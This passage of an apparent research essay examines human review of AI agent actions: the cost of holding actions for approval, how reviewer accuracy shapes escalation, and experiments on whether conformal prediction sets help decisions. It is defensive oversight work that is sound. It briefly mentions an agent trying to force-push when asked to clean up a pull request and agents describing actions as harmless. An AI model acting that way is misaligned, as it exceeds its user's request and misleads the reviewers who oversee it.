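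A reviewer can approve an action before it happens or inspect it later. Approval beforehand lets the reviewer prevent harm, but the agent has to wait. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes reviewing every command as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Later review causes no delay, but it helps only if someone can still undo the damage.

Suppose the same reviewer would see the action either way. Let D be the part of the loss that later review could not undo, and w the cost of waiting. Holding is worthwhile when

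u(1 − e)D > w.

If an action has a 1% chance of being unsafe, reviewers miss a fifth of unsafe actions and the wait costs $5, the overseer should hold the action for review when the irreversible damage it could cause exceeds $625. Claude Code divides actions in a similar but rougher way. It lets the agent edit files inside the project without a classifier check, because the user can review and reverse the edits using version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go through the classifier before they run, unless a permission rule already allows them.

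Later review can also produce labels for actions the monitor allowed, which Skalse and colleagues assume are never available.

### Measuring the human path

Most evaluations of escalation stop at the moment when the case reaches a person. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, evaluate the agent, the escalation rule and the reviewers as one system. If the system accepts a share A of the agent's results without review, its reliability is

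R = A × s + (1 − A) × h,

where s is the success rate among the accepted results and h is the success rate among those that a human reviewed.

The researchers applied this to 16 AI agents that audited patient records. A typical question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence, and cases below a confidence threshold went to a clinician. The researchers chose the threshold on 375 cases, aiming for reliability five percentage points above the target to leave a margin. They then tested it on another 375 cases, requiring a 95% lower confidence bound on reliability to reach the target.

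GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to meet a 76% accuracy target, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Comparing agents at a single target can mislead when an agent uses few distinct confidence values. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five, and could meet the target only by sending every case to a clinician.

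No clinician actually reviewed the escalated cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h was 90%, and this assumption strongly affects the results. Suppose that an agent's confidence carries no information, so that s is 72% whatever the threshold. To reach 76%, the share of cases that need review is

(0.76 − 0.72) / (h − 0.72),

which is 22% if h is 90% and 50% if h is 80%. If h is below 76%, no amount of review is enough. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated their analysis with h at 80%. Averaged over all the agents and 31 targets, the share of cases under review rose from 53.0% to 76.3%, and in 311 of the 496 combinations every case went to a clinician.

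They also calculate the lowest h (the share of escalated cases that clinicians resolve correctly) at which each chosen threshold would still pass. For the 76% target, h must be at least 68% for Sonnet 5's threshold and 81% for GPT-5.4's. An overseer can compare real reviewers' accuracy with these minimums. The comparison has to use escalated cases, because these are likely to be harder than average and reviewers may do worse on them than on a random sample. h can also change with the threshold, because a different threshold would escalate different cases.

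To measure how many unsafe actions reviewers miss, an overseer can plant known examples in the queue, as Anthropic did with its testers. If reviewers catch all of 14 planted cases, the overseer can be 95% confident that they miss at most a fifth of such cases, since reviewers who missed a fifth would catch all 14 only about 4% of the time (0.8^14). If reviewers miss one case, the overseer needs 22 planted cases to reach the same conclusion. These figures apply to real unsafe actions only if the planted ones are equally hard to recognise and reviewers see them at the same point in a long shift.

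## Do people decide better when they are shown a set?

A system can use a prediction set to decide whether to send a case to a reviewer, and it can also show the reviewer the set. A short list of likely answers might help, but people could also trust it too much or lose time reading it. Several experiments have tested whether seeing a set helps people label images or short texts.

### A preregistered trial

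*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, by Jesse Cresswell and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 450 paid participants. The researchers published their plan in advance, but later replaced one unsuitable dataset and changed the statistical test. Each participant did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds (20 possible labels), naming the emotion in a Reddit comment (10 labels), or saying what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to (20 labels).

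For each task, 50 people got no help, 50 saw the model's three most probable labels, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set. Everyone could choose any label and learned the right answer after each response. The screen didn't show the model's probabilities or its ranking of the labels.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers measured how often the lists of three contained the right label, then calibrated the conformal sets to the same coverage. Both kinds of list came from the same model, so any difference in accuracy had to come from their length. Conformal sets can be shorter on average at equal coverage because they shrink on easy cases and grow on hard ones, and these averaged 1.7, 2.5 and 1.8 labels instead of three. The design therefore measures the value of letting the size vary, but it can't show whether any benefit comes from the size indicating how sure the model is or from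 shorter lists being easier to use.

The effect sizes below are differences in average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation between participants.

| Task | List of three against no help | Conformal set against no help | Conformal set against list of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

For emotions, average accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three, a gain of about two correct answers in 50 comments. Conformal sets made people significantly faster only in the task with names, where the effect size was 0.9 compared with both alternatives.

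An unplanned analysis suggests that people gained most from singletons, the sets with only one label. The conformal method produced these when the model was confident, while the fixed list still left people to choose among three labels. In a further group of 50, the researchers enlarged the emotion sets from 2.49 to 2.77 labels on average at the same coverage target, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. Accuracy for a set of any given size was about the same as before, but fewer sets were singletons.

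In two of the three tasks, the model alone was more accurate than people with its help. It labelled 67.2% of the emotions correctly, compared with 59.1% for people who saw its conformal sets. If only accuracy mattered, those people should have left the decision to the model. People with conformal sets tended to do worse than people without help on objects the model often got wrong, such as bandages and batteries, which are the cases where an overseer most needs an independent judgement.

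### Making people choose from the set

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested whether people should be free to choose a label outside the set. The 2,751 participants gave 194,407 answers about noisy photographs with 16 possible labels. Under the strict rule, people had to pick a label from the set unless it was empty. Under the lenient rule, they could also answer "Other" and pick any label. The model alone was right 84.8% of the time, and people without help 76.0%.

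The strict rule gave higher accuracy across the whole range of error rates that worked well. It forces a mistake whenever the set omits the right label, but the lenient rule prevented few of these mistakes. People found the right label outside the set less often than they answered wrongly when the set contained it. (Some of those wrong answers came from inside the set, where the strict rule wouldn't have prevented them, so this comparison overstates the harm of letting people leave the set.)

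Designers can choose the error rate to suit people, by weighing the difficulty of choosing from large sets against the mistakes people make when a small set leaves out the right label. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez searched for the best rate using people's answers. They assumed that someone who picks the right label from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that contained it. This let them infer from each answer how that person would have done at many other error rates, so the search needed fewer answers. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) cites another method, which builds the sets greedily and led to higher human accuracy than standard conformal sets.

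Under the strict rule, a reviewer must choose a label from the monitor's set. If the monitor has only two labels, the reviewer has a choice only when the set contains both, so the rule amounts to acting on single-label sets and escalating ambiguous ones. The strict rule did well in an experiment where the model was more accurate than people, but a reviewer who has information the monitor lacks, such as what the user agreed to, may have better reasons to overrule it.

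### Familiar and unfamiliar images

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, compared sets with more familiar displays. They asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. A quarter of the participants saw no predictions, a quarter saw the model's top label with its probability, a quarter saw the top ten labels with their probabilities, and a quarter saw a conformal set without probabilities. The researchers added effects such as blur, snow and frost to 12 of the 16 photographs to make them unfamiliar to the model.

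Overall accuracy was 41% without predictions, 63% with the top label, 64% with the top ten and 66% with the set. The differences were larger for particular kinds of photograph:

| Photographs | Average set size | Top label | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, hard, smaller sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Altered, easy | 17 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Altered, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
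| Altered, hard, larger sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On the easy altered photographs, the top label was always right, so a set only added wrong answers to read. On hard unaltered photographs, accuracy with sets fell from 74.2% to 52.8% when the average set size rose from 8 labels to about 52.

The sets' advantage on the hard altered photographs is partly due to what each display contained. The right label was in 90% of the sets, but in only 60% of the top-ten lists in the third row and 20% in the fourth. The top label was almost always wrong. People without predictions were right 23.6% of the time in the third row and 52.2% in the fourth. In the fourth row, people shown sets did no better than people without predictions, and the other two displays made people less accurate.

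Unlike Cresswell's trial, this experiment therefore doesn't compare displays with equal coverage. It also doesn't show how people respond when a shift breaks the guarantee, because the sets for the chosen photographs still contained the right label about as often as before. Participants overestimated how much each display had helped them. On average they would have paid $1.78 to use the sets again, although the sets had raised their earnings by only about a dollar.

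### Unequal benefit

Sets can help people more with some groups of cases than with others. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), another study from Cresswell's group, compared the gains in human accuracy across groups in three datasets. Sets usually helped, but in two datasets the gains were unequal. In one of these, participants' accuracy improved less on groups where the model was less accurate, such as older people.

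Calibrating the sets to have equal coverage in every group made the inequality worse. For some groups, people then did worse than with no help. In the third dataset, sets with equal coverage caused inequality even though ordinary conformal sets had not. A likely reason is that groups on which the model is less accurate need larger sets to reach the same coverage, and people find larger sets harder to use. An overseer who calibrates a monitor separately for each language, for example, might give reviewers the least helpful sets in the languages where the monitor performs worst.

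### What a set leaves undecided

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that someone who wants the lowest average loss has no well-defined best way to use a set, because the set doesn't indicate how likely each of its members is. In one of their examples, three outcomes A, B and C have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a set with 95% coverage contains B and C. One person might divide the 95% between B and C in proportion to their prior probabilities, which gives 63% for B, 32% for C and 5% for A. Another might rule out A and treat B and C as equally likely. The two could reasonably make different decisions.

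Someone who knew how often each outcome had occurred when a particular set appeared could work out the best decision without directly using the coverage guarantee. People seldom have such a record, and they use sets in different ways. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, about 39% of the people with conformal sets said they looked at the predictions first and then judged them, and about 23% said they formed their own view first and then checked it against the set.

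People also misread the guarantee as a statement about the set in front of them. Hullman and colleagues point to applied research that describes conformal prediction as a "personalized" measure of uncertainty, although its coverage is an average over many cases. The trial by Cresswell and colleagues presented it the same way, with a screen in the emotion task that read "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by the labels in that set. This misreading could be harmful when the sets come from a monitor. In the earlier example with rare harm, both labels had 90% coverage, but 93% of the {unsafe} verdicts were wrong.

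A calibrated probability avoids this problem, because among all the cases to which the monitor gives a 30% probability of being unsafe, 30% are unsafe. Anyone who wants the lowest average loss can use it in Chow's rule. A two-label monitor has only one probability to calibrate, which greatly weakens one argument for sets, that calibrating probabilities for many labels takes an impractical amount of data. But a calibrated probability reflects only the information available to the monitor. A reviewer who knows more about the user's wishes still has to combine that knowledge with the probability, and a set doesn't remove that difficulty.

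### When a set is all a decision maker needs

A set can be the right summary for someone who wants protection against bad outcomes instead of the best average. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, describe a decision maker who chooses an action a(x) for each case x and promises a minimum utility ν(x). Let u(a, y) be the utility of action a when the true label is y. The promise must hold at least a share 1 − α of the time:

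P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The aim is to make the average promise as high as possible. Suppose the decision maker sees only a prediction set C, knows only that its marginal coverage is at least 1 − α, and has chosen an α below one half. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy, judged by the least favourable data distribution, is then to pick the action with the best worst case in the set:

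a(C) = the action a that maximises the minimum of u(a, y) over all y in C.

The main theorem compares this decision maker with one who knows the full distribution of the data. Both can achieve the same highest average promise, provided that the first receives the best possible sets. The first can do at least as well because the set for each case can contain exactly the labels for which the action of the best fully informed policy would keep its promise. The true label is in this set exactly when the promise holds, so coverage is at least 1 − α, and applying the worst-case rule to the set gives a promise at least as high. Conversely, any sets with this coverage lead to promises that hold often enough, so their average can't be higher than that of the best fully informed policy.

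The theorem requires sets designed for the decision maker's own utilities. Applying a single threshold to a nonconformity score generally doesn't produce such sets, so an ordinary conformal set may lose information that matters for the decision. Kiyani and colleagues give a method for building suitable sets from a model's estimated probabilities. The guarantees hold at the chosen rate even if the estimates are poor, but better estimates allow guarantees of higher utility. The theorem describes an ideal decision maker and doesn't show that people would follow the rule.

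### One decision with a probability and with a set

Suppose that allowing an unsafe action costs $20, blocking a safe one costs $15, and a review costs $10 and always gives the right answer. Suppose also that one action has a 0.40 probability of being unsafe and another has a 0.60 probability. With the running example's threshold of 0.64, both get the set {safe, unsafe}.

| Choice | Average loss at 0.40 | Average loss at 0.60 | Worst loss for {safe, unsafe} |
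|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | $8 | $12 | $20 |
| Block | $9 | $6 | $15 |
| Review | $10 | $10 | $10 |

An overseer who trusts the probabilities and wants the lowest average loss allows the first action and blocks the second. An overseer who sees only the sets and applies the worst-case rule sends both to review. If the probabilities are right, this costs an extra $2 for the first action and $4 for the second. But review can protect against wrong probabilities. If the first action's true probability is 0.90, for example, allowing it would cost $18 on average, which is $8 more than review.

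The worst-case rule protects only against the labels in the set. If an action's set is {safe}, the rule ignores the possibility of harm and allows the action, however severe that harm would be. The set may miss the true label in a share α of cases, and the rule takes no account of how large the losses are when it does. The rule therefore can't replace the list of actions that always need approval.

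### What carries over to reviewers of AI behaviour

In the labelling experiments, a set could help people by narrowing the choice. The set {safe, unsafe} rules nothing out, so it can't help a reviewer this way. It is useful because it prompts a review, and how much it helps the reviewer depends on the evidence that comes with it.

In the case of the agent that wanted to force-push after its user asked it to clean up a pull request, a reviewer who sees only {safe, unsafe} has to find the problem in the transcript. If the monitor also sends the user's request and the command, the reviewer knows immediately which question to answer. The coverage guarantee doesn't apply to this evidence, so the reviewer also needs access to the full transcript in case the monitor picked the wrong passage. More specific labels would help too. A reviewer who sees {routine, deletes data} knows to look for a deletion,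 which is closer to the kind of help the experiments tested.

It is less certain that an ambiguous set makes reviewers more careful. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, participants took longer over cases with larger sets whether or not they were shown the sets, probably because those cases were harder.

These experiments are only weak evidence about reviewers of AI behaviour. The participants were members of the public who labelled photographs or short texts, each with one accepted answer, and none of them judged an AI system's actions. Reviewers of an agent may have to read long transcripts in which harm is rare and the right verdict is open to dispute, and they may never learn whether they were right. The agent may also have described its action in a way that makes it look harmless. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* points out that people in earlier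 studies received a single set and then decided. A reviewer might instead question the agent or ask for more information.

People rely heavily on the predictions they see, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI oversight. In Cresswell's trial, people shown conformal sets chose a label from the set 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the task. In the experiment with altered photographs, people were less accurate with wrong top labels than with no predictions. A reviewer who sees a mistaken {safe} may well accept it, so random checks of unflagged actions should hide the monitor's verdict.

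An overseer can test directly whether seeing a set helps reviewers by planting unsafe actions and randomly assigning reviewers to different displays. One group could see no monitor output, another the set, a third a calibrated probability, and a fourth the set with the relevant evidence. Each group needs about 200 independent reviews of planted actions for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the miss rate from 20% in one group to 10% in another. The overseer should also compare false alarms, because a display that makes reviewers block more of everything would also reduce misses.
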